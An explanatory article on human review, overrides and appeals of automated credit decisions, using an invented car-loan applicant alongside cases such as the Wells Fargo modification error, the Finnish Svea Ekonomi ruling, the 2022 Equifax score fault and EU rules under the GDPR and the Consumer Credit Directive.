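# Human review and override of automated credit decisions, and what happens when loan officers are removed

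## How does an automated credit decision work, and where can a person change it?

In an automated credit decision, a lender's software approves or refuses an application, or sets the price of the credit, without a person deciding the individual case. It estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and compares that estimate and some other figures with limits the lender's managers have chosen.

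Fifty years ago, a loan officer assessed the application, usually met the applicant at a bank, and made the decision. When the United States adopted its fair lending laws in that period, many people saw the officer's discretion as a likely source of discrimination against women and racial minorities, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). Much of that discretion has since passed to software. Lenders differ greatly in what their staff can still do about a mistaken refusal, or about a model that refuses the wrong people.

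Human review is a fresh look at a decision by a person with the power to change it. A reviewer can correct a mistake that affected a refused applicant. By reading files, they may also notice an error in the lender's model before it shows up in the accounts. Whether staff can do either depends on the stage at which they review a decision and what they are allowed to change.

### From application to answer

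Car loans in the United States are a good example because lenders use both software and people to make credit decisions, and they describe their methods when they sell securities backed by the loans. *When Models Fail* (2025), a working paper on car lending before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, bases its account of the process partly on those descriptions.

Around 90% of the country's car loans go through a dealer. Once the buyer has agreed on a car and a price, the dealership's finance agent sends an application electronically to one or more lenders. It includes the buyer's address, monthly income, housing costs and Social Security number, the details of the car and the proposed loan terms. Ruth Hanley, an invented buyer, is a bus mechanic who wants to borrow $24,000 over six years for a used pickup, with payments of about $410 a month. She normally earns $3,900 a month, but last month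 she took two weeks of unpaid leave to look after her father. The finance agent has copied $1,950 from her latest payslip into the income field.

The lender now obtains a report on Ruth from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments. Lenders often choose among the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) based on which has the best files for the applicant's area. If Ruth has borrowed enough, the report includes a FICO score, a standard measure of creditworthiness. The lender also calculates its own score, using a formula that an outside scoring company developed for it. The scores and the structure of the deal determine her tier, which sets the price of her loan.

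The lender's system then uses the applicant's score to approve or refuse the loan. In the simplest case, it approves anyone who scores at or above a cut-off set by the lender. Car lenders' systems also consider the size of the loan relative to the car's value, the monthly payment and total debts relative to income, and the car's age and mileage. Many different combinations of these factors and the scores can lead to approval. A lender can also set policy rules, which are fixed limits that apply however good the score is.

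Ruth's application can be approved automatically, refused automatically or referred to a person for a decision. The system refers an application when a figure falls outside the limits for automatic approval (presumably without being bad enough for a refusal), or when the data is incomplete or contradictory, for example because a Social Security number and an address do not match.

A referred file goes to a credit analyst, who acts as the loan officer in this process. The analyst reads the application, the bureau report, the debt and payment ratios and any history the applicant has with the lender, and may contact the dealer to clear up doubtful information. The analyst does not see all the factors the system used, and works instead from the lender's underwriting guidelines. This keeps the analyst from simply copying the system's reasoning, but the analyst may also be unable to tell whether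 the system reacted to a real weakness or a typing error, and so have little to report to whoever maintains the model.

The automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that set the standards for much of American mortgage lending, return either "Accept" or "Caution", and a "Caution" calls for manual underwriting. The Federal Housing Administration's scorecard works the same way, with "Refer" in place of "Caution". Unlike a car lender's system, these mortgage systems do not refuse applications by themselves.

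### Four powers over one refusal

Suppose Ruth's score is 705, well above the lender's cut-off of 640. The lender also has a policy rule against any loan whose payment exceeds 15% of monthly income. Ruth's $410 payment would be 21% of her $1,950 income for the month, so the system refuses her. The same payment would be 10.5% of her usual monthly pay.

People at the lender may hold four different, easily confused powers over a case like this. The power to decide referred cases doesn't help Ruth, because the system never referred hers. If her application had contained a second error, such as an address that didn't match her Social Security number, an analyst would have opened the file and might have noticed the payslip too. Analysts at car lenders can also approve a loan on condition that the buyer finds a co-applicant, pays more up front or picks a cheaper car.

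An override is a person's decision that differs from the model's, counting the policy rules as part of the model. A single override would solve Ruth's problem, but someone with the authority would have to open a file that the system has already closed. Nothing in the process described so far prompts anyone to do that, though the dealer might call someone they know at the lender. A lender can truthfully say that its staff may override any decision even if they see almost no refused files.

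An appeal lets the applicant ask the lender to review the decision. Ruth sends in three months of payslips and a reviewer looks at them. Unless the reviewer has the power to override the decision, the appeal can only produce another explanation of the refusal. The answer may also come too late, because the dealer may have sent her application to several lenders and she may already have taken a more expensive loan from one of the others.

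A person can also change the model or stop it. For example, someone who notices that the income rule keeps catching people who had one short month can rewrite it to use a three-month average or to refer such cases. This helps later applicants in Ruth's position, but it helps Ruth only if the lender also reviews its old refusals. Analysts seldom seem to have this power. In the German lending process described in *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), managers decide the rules and IT staff build them into the system. Lenders can't count on the model to correct itself either. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article from the European Central Bank's supervisors, reports that none of the 13 banks in their workshops lets a model keep learning once it is in use.

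Some errors can be corrected only by someone who can change the model. Coots and colleagues studied an American online platform whose software sets both approval and price. They found that loans to women earned 9.1% a year, against 8.3% for loans to men, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. They attribute the gap to a model that overestimates women's risk, although the platform withheld its own risk score, so they tested a model they had trained on the same variables. A reviewer would see nothing unusual in any one of these loans, because the error appears only across thousands of them. Changing the model would also be difficult, because the correction the researchers tested adds race and gender to it, which they conclude would violate fair lending law.

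None of the four powers would have been necessary if someone had questioned the $1,950 before the system ran. Züger and colleagues found that advisers at German bank branches help customers enter their finances correctly. People who apply online mostly have to do this themselves.

### Overrides in both directions

In a low-side override, a person approves a case that the model would refuse, such as Ruth's, while in a high-side override, a person refuses a case that the model would approve.

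The main argument for letting staff override a model is that the model uses hard information, while a loan officer can also use soft information. Hard information is what the lender records in numbers, such as income, debts and scores. Soft information comes from conversation and context, such as why the applicant's income dropped, whether their job is safe and how they dealt with trouble before.

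Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on German consumer lending, ten of them employees of lenders, and heard about overrides in both directions. A credit risk manager said that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating, or find reasons against one with a good rating. An adviser described a customer who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The money would comfortably last the ten months until his pension started, but the adviser said no rating system could account for such a case, and the data showed no income. Another banker recalled parents on parental leave whose home loan a colleague had processed entirely by hand.

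The severance payment, the pension date and Ruth's two weeks of leave are hard information, just as a salary is. They became soft information because the form had no field for them. A lender could probably avoid a fair share of its low-side overrides by asking better questions at the start, though some cases will always depend on facts that the form doesn't cover.

Soft information can also count against the applicant. One adviser described colleagues in the credit department who object to a sound business customer because the bank once had a default in the same industry. The adviser said a machine would ignore that memory, which could be an advantage or a disadvantage. These accounts all come from bankers describing their own judgement. They are decent evidence that overrides happen, but bankers have some reason to rate their own judgement highly, so the accounts are weak evidence that the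 overrides are right.

### Approving each decision, or watching the system

In the German process, the system shows staff a coloured light. Green means that they should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should generally reject it. If the light is yellow, the loan officer turns to a risk analyst, who reviews the application individually. A member of staff is therefore involved in every decision, even if only to follow the recommendation. This fits the European Commission's definition of a "human in the loop", which Züger and colleagues cite: "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The Commission doubted that so much involvement was possible or desirable.

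Someone who monitors a system watches totals, such as the approval rate, the share of referrals and the number of borrowers falling behind, and steps in when one of them changes. Decisions go out to applicants without waiting for that person, and Ruth appears only as one more refusal in the count. Monitoring is also slow in lending, because loans take time to go bad. *When Models Fail* measures default over 36 months, and such later figures showed that the performance of automated loans had worsened after the pandemic began.

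An employee who must approve each decision could stop the refusal of Ruth's application before she hears of it. But the employee might not, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Many systems fall somewhere between these arrangements. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's conduct regulator for finance, used the label "semi-autonomous" in their 2024 survey of AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that the label covers systems that make a range of decisions alone but need human oversight for "critical or ambiguous decisions". A car lender that refers its doubtful cases to a person fits this description, but in practice the system's own rules determine which cases are doubtful. Ruth's case did not count as doubtful because the system's figures, though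 wrong, gave a clear answer. Singh and colleagues heard from their 13 banks about another principle, which is to give higher-risk decisions more human validation, but they warn against generalising from so small a group. A $24,000 car loan would not rank high on that scale.

### How common automated lending is

The best figures on individual loans come from the American car market, because lenders that issue public securities backed by car loans must report on each loan, and the reports show whether a system or a person underwrote it. *When Models Fail* analyses this data for January 2019 to September 2020. Seven lenders relied entirely on automated underwriting: Capital One, CarMax, Carvana, Exeter Finance, Ford Credit, Mercedes-Benz Financial and World Omni. Eight used both methods, including the finance companies of Toyota, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen. Fifth Third Bank used only people.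 The type of business does not explain the split, since Ford's finance company automated all its underwriting and Toyota's did not.

At the lenders that used more than one underwriting method, software alone underwrote 74.6% of 312,410 loans. That figure excludes borrowers with credit scores below 600 and all refused applications, which produce no loan to report. The true share of automated decisions could therefore be higher or lower.

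A small difference in credit score could determine whether a person or software underwrote a loan. At Nissan's finance company, the likelihood of automated underwriting jumped by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 points at a score of 660 and by 24 at 700. Software handled only about a third of the loans close to these thresholds. The overall rate of automation barely changed when the pandemic began.

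Online lenders can automate more of the credit decision than most car lenders do. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited approved and priced its personal loans without human intervention. Their main analysis covers 79,251 of these loans from 2019.

More recent surveys count firms and systems, which is less useful than counting loans. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a new edition of their survey in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. Of the 105 that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, and 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take actions such as approving customer outcomes,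 even counting planned deployments.

The survey doesn't show how many credit decisions British lenders leave to machines, because it covers all of finance and its figures on autonomy concern agents, a recent kind of software. A scorecard with a cut-off can refuse thousands of people without any agent. The German systems with the coloured lights, which some of the staff call AI, run on fixed rules and involve no machine learning. Surveys of AI therefore leave out much automated lending, and they also count AI scores that a loan officer only consults. The same caution applies to the ECB's finding that more of the large banks it supervises used AI for credit scoring in 2024 than in 2023, and to a Central Bank of Kenya survey. Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders* reports that half of the lenders in that survey had not adopted AI, and that 65% of those that had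 were using it to score credit risk.

Allica Bank, a British lender to small businesses, is nevertheless using an AI agent to decide live loan applications from two large brokers, according to nocash.ro's *Allica Bank introduces fully-automated agentic AI loan decisions in minutes* (2026). The agent takes a loan request from an ordinary email, writes back if something is missing, runs the data through the bank's decision engine and emails the answer, with no person involved. If the bank's account is accurate, the newly automated part is reading and checking the application, the stage at which somebody might have asked Ruth about her payslip.

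## Why should a refused applicant be able to reach a person?

If nobody asks Ruth about her payslip before the system refuses her, her next chance is to complain afterwards. In *The Right to Contest AI*, the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the law should guarantee that chance. US proposals to regulate AI mostly deal with whole systems, for example through audits. Kaminski and Urban also want an individual right, modelled on due process, the principle that a government must give people notice and a hearing before taking something important from them. They would extend this right to decisions by private companies, including those about loans.

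Three independent arguments support a right of appeal. First, appeals let a lender correct mistakes. Second, applicants should be able to respond to a lender's judgment of them, even if this makes the lender's decisions no more accurate. Third, the lender can learn from appeals about faults that its own monitoring misses.

### Correcting mistakes

A refusal can be mistaken because the data are wrong, the software has a fault, or the form has no field for a relevant fact. Ruth's refusal involves wrong data and a missing field.

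From March 2010 to April 2018, an automated tool at Wells Fargo wrongly refused some struggling homeowners a loan modification, a change of terms that can save them from foreclosure. The tool overstated the attorneys' fees in foreclosure cases, which made these homeowners appear not to qualify. According to Fortune (2018), the bank turned down 870 customers who should have qualified, and about 545 of them lost their homes to foreclosure.

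Wells Fargo's first disclosure, in August 2018, put the number of affected customers at 625, according to *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*, a page by the plaintiffs' firm Class Law Group. The bank also maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals "Calculation Error" That Affected Customers' Mortgage Loans* (2018). It has a point, since some of these borrowers might have fallen behind again on easier terms, but they never got those terms.

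A person reviewing a single case would have had a decent chance of catching the error if they had worked out the sum by hand and compared the fees with the actual legal bills, because the wrong number was in each affected file. Running the file through the same tool again would have produced the same answer. A homeowner told only that they did not qualify would have had no reason to suspect the attorneys' fees, so an appeal would have depended on a reviewer who checked the inputs without a hint.

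### Being able to answer

Fair procedure is a reason to let people contest a decision even when no mistake is found. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025), a study of AI in courtrooms, separates this reason from the correction of errors. Letting people respond can matter in itself because it treats them with respect, either as individuals who can reason or as members of a community. If respect is the reason, a litigant should have a hearing even when it will not change the judgment.

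The argument for letting a refused applicant reach a person is weaker for a lender than for a court, because nobody has a right to borrow a stranger's money, but it probably still holds. A refusal can decide whether someone has a car to get to work, and an applicant can't bargain with a cut-off score. Chance also plays a part. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that different scoring rules produce different scores, so the same applicant could pass at one lender and fail at another. One rule may favour applicants with families or use their postcode, while another does neither. Applicants can reasonably expect a lender that has picked one rule out of many to give a reason and listen to their reply, even if it need not hold anything like a trial.

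In one Finnish case, a refused applicant was given no reason he could respond to. In July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online on credit. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the fullest account of the case, the company first told him that it did not have to justify its decision. It then explained that an outside service had scored him statistically, and agreed that this might seem unfair.

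The man had no record of missed payments, and the company had not asked about his income. The scoring system therefore relied on his age, gender, mother tongue and where he lived. It gave fewer points to groups in which poor credit records were more common, so men scored lower than women and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

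The system had worked as designed, but the man would have had reason to complain even if all the company's facts and group statistics had been accurate, because it had considered almost nothing that he had done. In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that the company had discriminated against him on several grounds at once. It prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. The company said it would appeal but never did.

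The tribunal ruled on one refusal, two years and eight months after it happened, so the case does not show how many other people the same points system turned away, though there were probably many. In a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said the procedure was not exceptional.

A reviewer with the power to override could have asked this man for proof of income and approved him the same week, but the points system would have stayed in place for the next man. To expose it, the reviewer would have had to change "male" to "female" in the file, score it again and notice that the answer had changed.

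The company's first reply also shows why applicants need an explanation to appeal effectively. As Metikoš and van Domselaar note, Kaminski and Urban call contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor". EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* describes a separate order requiring the company to explain to a customer who had complained how its automated decision worked. Even a good explanation has limits. Kaminski and Urban distinguish schemes that emphasise procedure from schemes that give people substantive rights. The Finnish man needed a substantive right, because a hearing before a reviewer who had to apply the same points would not have helped him.

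### What appeals can tell a lender

Mistaken approvals eventually show up in a lender's accounts as unpaid loans, but mistaken refusals don't, because the applicant never gets a chance to repay. This is the best reason to think that appeals give a lender information it can't easily get elsewhere. Two wrong refusals a week would be hard to spot in the totals of a bank the size of Wells Fargo, but a homeowner with a copy of the legal bill might have identified the problem.

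Still, ignorance was only part of Wells Fargo's problem. Orrick (2020), a law firm, summarises the borrowers' claim that the bank discovered the error in 2013 and did not fully resolve it until 2018. According to *Litigation Developments*, a note by the law firm WBK, the bank had detected the error twice before its comprehensive fix. More appeals might have added pressure, but at least some of the bank's staff already knew about the error.

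The Equifax fault of 2022 is a harder test because it began outside the lenders. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out findings that Equifax neither admitted nor denied. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The software began to measure time from a fixed date instead of the current one, which distorted data such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The fault lasted until 8 April. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

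Equifax (2022) gave a slightly different account, in which the fault ended on 6 April and fewer than 300,000 people saw their scores shift by 25 points or more. That larger number probably includes scores that went up. Equifax also stressed that a changed score need not change the decision, which is true, since a person well above the cut-off would have passed anyway. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse terms. The fault was widespread. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* cites a Freddie Mac alert that about 12% of the scores released in those three weeks may have been wrong.

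Suppose an applicant to Ruth's lender should have scored 650, but the fault reduced the score to 625. The lender's cut-off is 640, so the system refuses the application. If the applicant appeals, the reviewer sees a score of 625 and a credit report with no errors, because the fault changed the scores but not the reports. The reviewer might order a score from Experian or TransUnion, and might approve the loan if that score is higher. But scores from different bureaus often differ, so neither the reviewer nor the applicant would learn that anything was wrong at Equifax.

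The fault was also over before many appeals could have arrived. Newser's *Equifax Provided Wrong Credit Scores for Millions*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, dates the first warnings to lenders to May and the public statement to August. Equifax then advised people who thought the fault had affected them to contact their lender. This put the burden on applicants, who had no way of knowing their correct score. Lenders could have done much better by getting a list of the affected scores and reopening the refusals themselves.

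A cluster of complaints from puzzled consumers in late March might have alerted somebody, but the CFPB's findings on how Equifax handled ordinary disputes make it seem unlikely that anyone was looking for one. Equifax processed about 765,000 disputes a month from people who believed their credit reports were wrong. Those who complained online had to choose from a short list of descriptions, which covered less than a quarter of the codes Equifax used internally. Equifax usually passed the complaint to the company that had supplied the disputed information, which replied with a two-digit code. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax accepted the reply without review. Its agents did not look at most of the documents people uploaded, although its own policy required them to, and it had no process for checking whether a particular supplier made repeated errors.

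Equifax received a huge amount of information about its errors and used very little of it. The CFPB ordered it to start measuring, for each supplier, how often people had to dispute the same item again, how often the supplier's replies made no sense and how often the supplier just confirmed the disputed information. A lender could similarly record the cause of each reversal on appeal and count the causes every month.

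### Money and new mistakes

Suppose an appeal takes half an hour of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, and one appeal in ten succeeds. The lender then spends $200 on reviewers for every refusal it reverses. Ruth would pay about $5,500 in interest over six years. Part of that covers the lender's own costs and losses, but reversing her refusal is probably still worth $200, while reversing one for a $300 online purchase isn't. Correcting mistakes is therefore a good reason to offer appeals for mortgages and car loans, but a weak one for very small loans.

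Fair procedure is a stronger reason to let applicants reach a person, because its value does not depend on how many refusals the lender reverses. A lender can still reasonably choose, based on cost, whether an applicant gets a conversation or only a letter from someone who has read the file. Learning from appeals costs the least, because a lender can learn a good deal from a sample of them. Ignoring a fault can also be expensive. Under the settlement that WBK describes, Wells Fargo's borrowers were entitled to between $14,000 and $116,502 each.

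Reviewers may also make decisions worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* says that people can respond to new arguments and facts in a way that a mechanical process can't, but that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. If this holds for lending, the argument from correction is much weaker. The other two arguments would still hold, because a fallible person can still hear an applicant, and a lender can learn even from an appeal that its reviewer decided badly.

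### The applicants who never appeal

The Finnish man had to reject the company's first answer, take his case to an ombudsman and wait more than a year for the investigation to finish. Many people would have given up and paid for the building materials some other way. A right of appeal helps people who know they can complain and have the confidence and time to do it.

Appeals could make lending less equal. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 graduates and 100 people without degrees. Forty of the graduates appeal, but only ten of the others do, and half of all appeals succeed. The lender has now corrected 20 refusals for graduates and five for everyone else, creating a gap that did not exist before. Abolishing appeals would close that gap only by leaving all 200 people refused, so the gap is a poor reason to abolish them. It would be better for the lender to look for similar cases whenever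 an appeal succeeds and reverse those refusals without waiting for anyone to ask.

The objection also concerns fair procedure, since a chance to answer does little for someone who can't use it. *Challenging the Machine*, which covers decisions by the American government, describes a constitutional requirement that the opportunity to contest be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Private lenders have no such constitutional duty, but the standard is sensible for them too. Equifax fell well short of it. The CFPB found that the company did not publish a list of the documents it accepted, or tell people why it had rejected theirs. Much of confident applicants' advantage comes from badly designed appeals, and lenders can reduce it by using clear forms and giving plain reasons.

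If a fault in a lender's model mainly harms people who rarely complain, the lender may receive few appeals and conclude that the model works well. It should never use the number of appeals to measure the number of mistakes. Staff can find some of these mistakes by reading a random sample of refused files, which might well have caught the error with attorneys' fees at Wells Fargo. But this would probably miss the mistake in Ruth's case, because her file didn't show that the payslip covered only half a month's work.

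One persistent complainant can sometimes change how other applicants are treated. The Finnish man's case ended a scoring practice that applied to everyone who used the company. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, later drew on the ruling when it reminded banks that they are responsible for their credit decisions even if an outside agency supplies the scores.

### Faults that look normal in every file

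Individual review is weakest against a fault that can't be seen in any single file, such as the apparent overpricing of women's loans that Coots and colleagues found. The argument that review corrects mistakes fails here. A borrower could still speak to a reviewer, but neither of them would know what problem to discuss.

Appeals wouldn't provide much information either. These women got their loans, so they had no refusal to appeal, and none of them could see what a man with the same finances would have paid.

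A right to a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose risk estimates match how borrowers actually repay, would be more useful to the women on that platform than a right to reach a person. It would not help Ruth, because even a perfectly calibrated model would refuse her. Its estimate would be correct for a mechanic who earned $1,950 a month.

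## What must lenders in the European Union provide?

European Union law gives refused applicants ways to reach a person, but no right to a loan or a well-calibrated model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main law on personal information, has covered refusals made by software alone since 2018. On 20 November 2026, a directive on consumer credit added a broader right to an explanation and a review. From December 2027, the AI Act will also regulate how lenders build and staff some of the systems behind their decisions.

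Suppose Ruth lives in Germany and wants the same loan, with every figure in euros. The lender's software refuses her for the same reason as before, and nobody at the lender has looked at her application.

### Refusals by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan is significant enough, and the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example.

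Article 22 applies only if a decision is based solely on automated processing, which can be hard to determine. Ruth's refusal is a clear case, since the finance agent only typed in her income. Decisions at the German banks with the coloured lights are harder to classify, because a member of staff approves or rejects every application. If that person really considers the file, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Just following the coloured light is probably not enough to avoid Article 22, but the applicant can't tell whether the staff member did more than that.

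Lenders must provide the safeguards in Article 22 when their software refuses people outright. This gives them an odd incentive to put a hurried employee between the software and the applicant, because they can then argue that they owe the applicant nothing under that article.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the Union's highest court, has read the "right not to be subject" to a decision made solely by software as a prohibition, so a lender can break the rule even if neither Ruth nor any other applicant objects. A lender may still leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if European or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents.

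Ruth's lender would probably argue that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. That argument is reasonable for a company that lends €300 at an online checkout, where the customer expects an answer in seconds. It is weaker for a car loan, because many lenders employ analysts who decide such loans, and saving money shouldn't be enough to make automation "necessary". Consent is also a weak basis, because it has to be freely given, and an applicant who can't get the loan without agreeing has little freedom to refuse.

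A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still offer applicants safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automated decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR normally gives organisations a month to respond to a request and up to two months more for complicated ones, so an applicant could wait three months for a response.

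Article 22 doesn't set out what the person who intervenes must know or be able to change. In the terms used earlier, it clearly gives Ruth an appeal, but it doesn't specify whether the reviewer must have the power to override the decision.

### When a credit score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from an outside company, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the company made the decision. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the predictions to other businesses.

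A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors had gone into the score or how much each had counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

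If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed OQ a proper explanation, because the lender had made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA had not made a decision. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

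According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, SCHUFA's scores clearly came from software and clearly affected people, but it was less clear that a score could count as a decision. In concluding that it could, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank which receives a poor score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". It also relied on the gap in protection that would otherwise exist, since the company that could explain the score would have no duty to do so.

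The argument about the gap is the more persuasive of the two. The finding about "almost all cases" describes how certain lenders behaved, so the result could differ for a lender that often approves people with poor scores or gives equal weight to income. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

The duties may also fall on a company that can't grant the loan. Someone at SCHUFA can correct a score, but if the lender has already filled its quota or the car has gone to another buyer, the correction only helps with the next application. The ruling changes little for Ruth. Her score was fine and the lender rejected her under its own rule on payments, so her complaint belongs with the lender.

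The CJEU's ruling also created a legal problem for SCHUFA. An agency that makes automated decisions needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a law firm's note, says it wasn't clear that any applied. SCHUFA has no loan contract with the people it scores. German law had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with Article 22, because the provision regulated only the use of scores. Germany has since replaced the provision.

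### What an explanation has to contain

After OQ's case settled who might owe an explanation, a second case, from Austria, settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a phone contract worth €10 a month because the customer, CK, had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, her credit score was good, so the refusal made no sense to her. She took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority.

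The dispute was about Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to see the data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had argued for years over whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the decision made about them. The recitals mention such a right, but Article 22 itself doesn't.

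In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person is entitled to an explanation of how an automated credit assessment reached its result about them, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit* reports that the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision.

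The company has to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation isn't enough, because few people could use either. The CJEU suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion suits Ruth's case well. Her lender could write that it had recorded a monthly income of €1,950, and that she would have passed the rule on payments with about €2,734. Ruth, who normally earns €3,900, would see at once that the lender had the wrong figure. She would learn much less from a list of the 40 variables in the scoring model.

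A company can still object that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets or another person's data. It must then give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. This doesn't guarantee disclosure, but a company can no longer withhold information merely by citing secrecy, as SCHUFA did.

The right to this kind of explanation is strongest for decisions under Article 22. If an employee refuses an applicant after reading a computer's recommendation, she can still ask for a copy of her data, which in Ruth's case would show the €1,950. But she has a much weaker claim to an explanation of how the computer reached its recommendation. This weakness was the largest gap in European lending law until November 2026.

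### The right to a review since November 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) replaced the 2008 rules on consumer credit. Governments must write a directive into national law, and lenders follow the national version. Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), contains the provisions on automated decisions.

Paragraph 8 applies whenever the assessment of an applicant's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". It omits the word "solely", so it also covers decisions by a bank employee who is helped by a coloured light or an analyst who reads a score from a credit bureau. The wording probably covers the ordinary consumer loans of nearly all modern lenders.

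Under the directive, the applicant can then request human intervention from the lender. As part of this, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant may also express their own point of view and ask the lender to review both its assessment of their creditworthiness and its decision to grant or refuse the loan.

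Ruth may ask the lender to review both its assessment, which found that the payment would take 21% of her income, and its decision to refuse her. If the lender corrected her income to €3,900 but didn't reconsider the refusal, it would have reviewed only the assessment. If it confirmed the refusal because 21% is above its 15% limit, without checking her income, it wouldn't have reviewed the assessment.

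Paragraph 9 requires lenders to inform applicants of a refusal without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must also tell applicants this, along with their right to "human assessment" and how to contest the decision. Telling applicants that they can complain should somewhat narrow the gap in appeals between confident people and others, but a notice at the bottom of a refusal email won't close it.

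The directive gives applicants a right to a review but doesn't oblige the lender to approve the loan. Its recitals say that a review "should not necessarily lead to the granting of credit", and that the lender may turn the applicant down even after a positive assessment. Ruth could prove that she earns €3,900, pass every rule the lender has and still not get the loan. A lender acting in good faith would normally approve her at that point, since it would earn money from the loan.

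Reviewers have less freedom to reverse a refusal. Under paragraph 6, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer making a low-side override therefore needs a new assessment that supports it, such as one based on Ruth's three payslips. Sympathy or a hunch about her character isn't enough. Paragraph 6 doesn't require such support for a high-side override. The rule protects people from debts they can't repay, but it also makes it easier for a cautious reviewer to confirm a refusal than to reverse one.

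If a reviewer assesses a borrower incorrectly and approves the loan, the lender can't later cancel the contract or make its terms worse for the borrower because of that error, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. This protects borrowers who have already received their money and gives reviewers another reason to be careful.

The lender must tell Ruth about a refusal without delay, but Article 18 sets no deadline for reviewing it, so she could lose the truck while she waits. The article also doesn't specify who must carry out the review or how senior they must be, so a lender could try to assign it to someone who never departs from the system's answer.

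Borrowers who are approved at a high price get less than those who are refused. Article 13, the European Union's *Personalised offers on the basis of automated processing* (2023), requires lenders to tell consumers clearly when an offer has been personalised by automated processing. In Europe, the women who seemed to pay too much on the American platform would have received that notice. They could also have asked for an explanation and review of the assessment, because paragraph 8 isn't limited to refusals, but none of these measures would have revealed the price gap.

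### Loans outside the directive

The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including very small loans and "buy now, pay later" schemes, in which a third party pays the shop and the customer repays the third party in instalments. It would therefore cover the credit that the Finnish man wanted for building materials if he applied today.

The Consumer Credit Directive probably wouldn't cover the phone contract of CK, the Austrian customer whose case established what a credit agency must explain. The directive's recitals exclude agreements for continuing services that the customer pays for in instalments while receiving them, so she would still have to rely on the GDPR alone.

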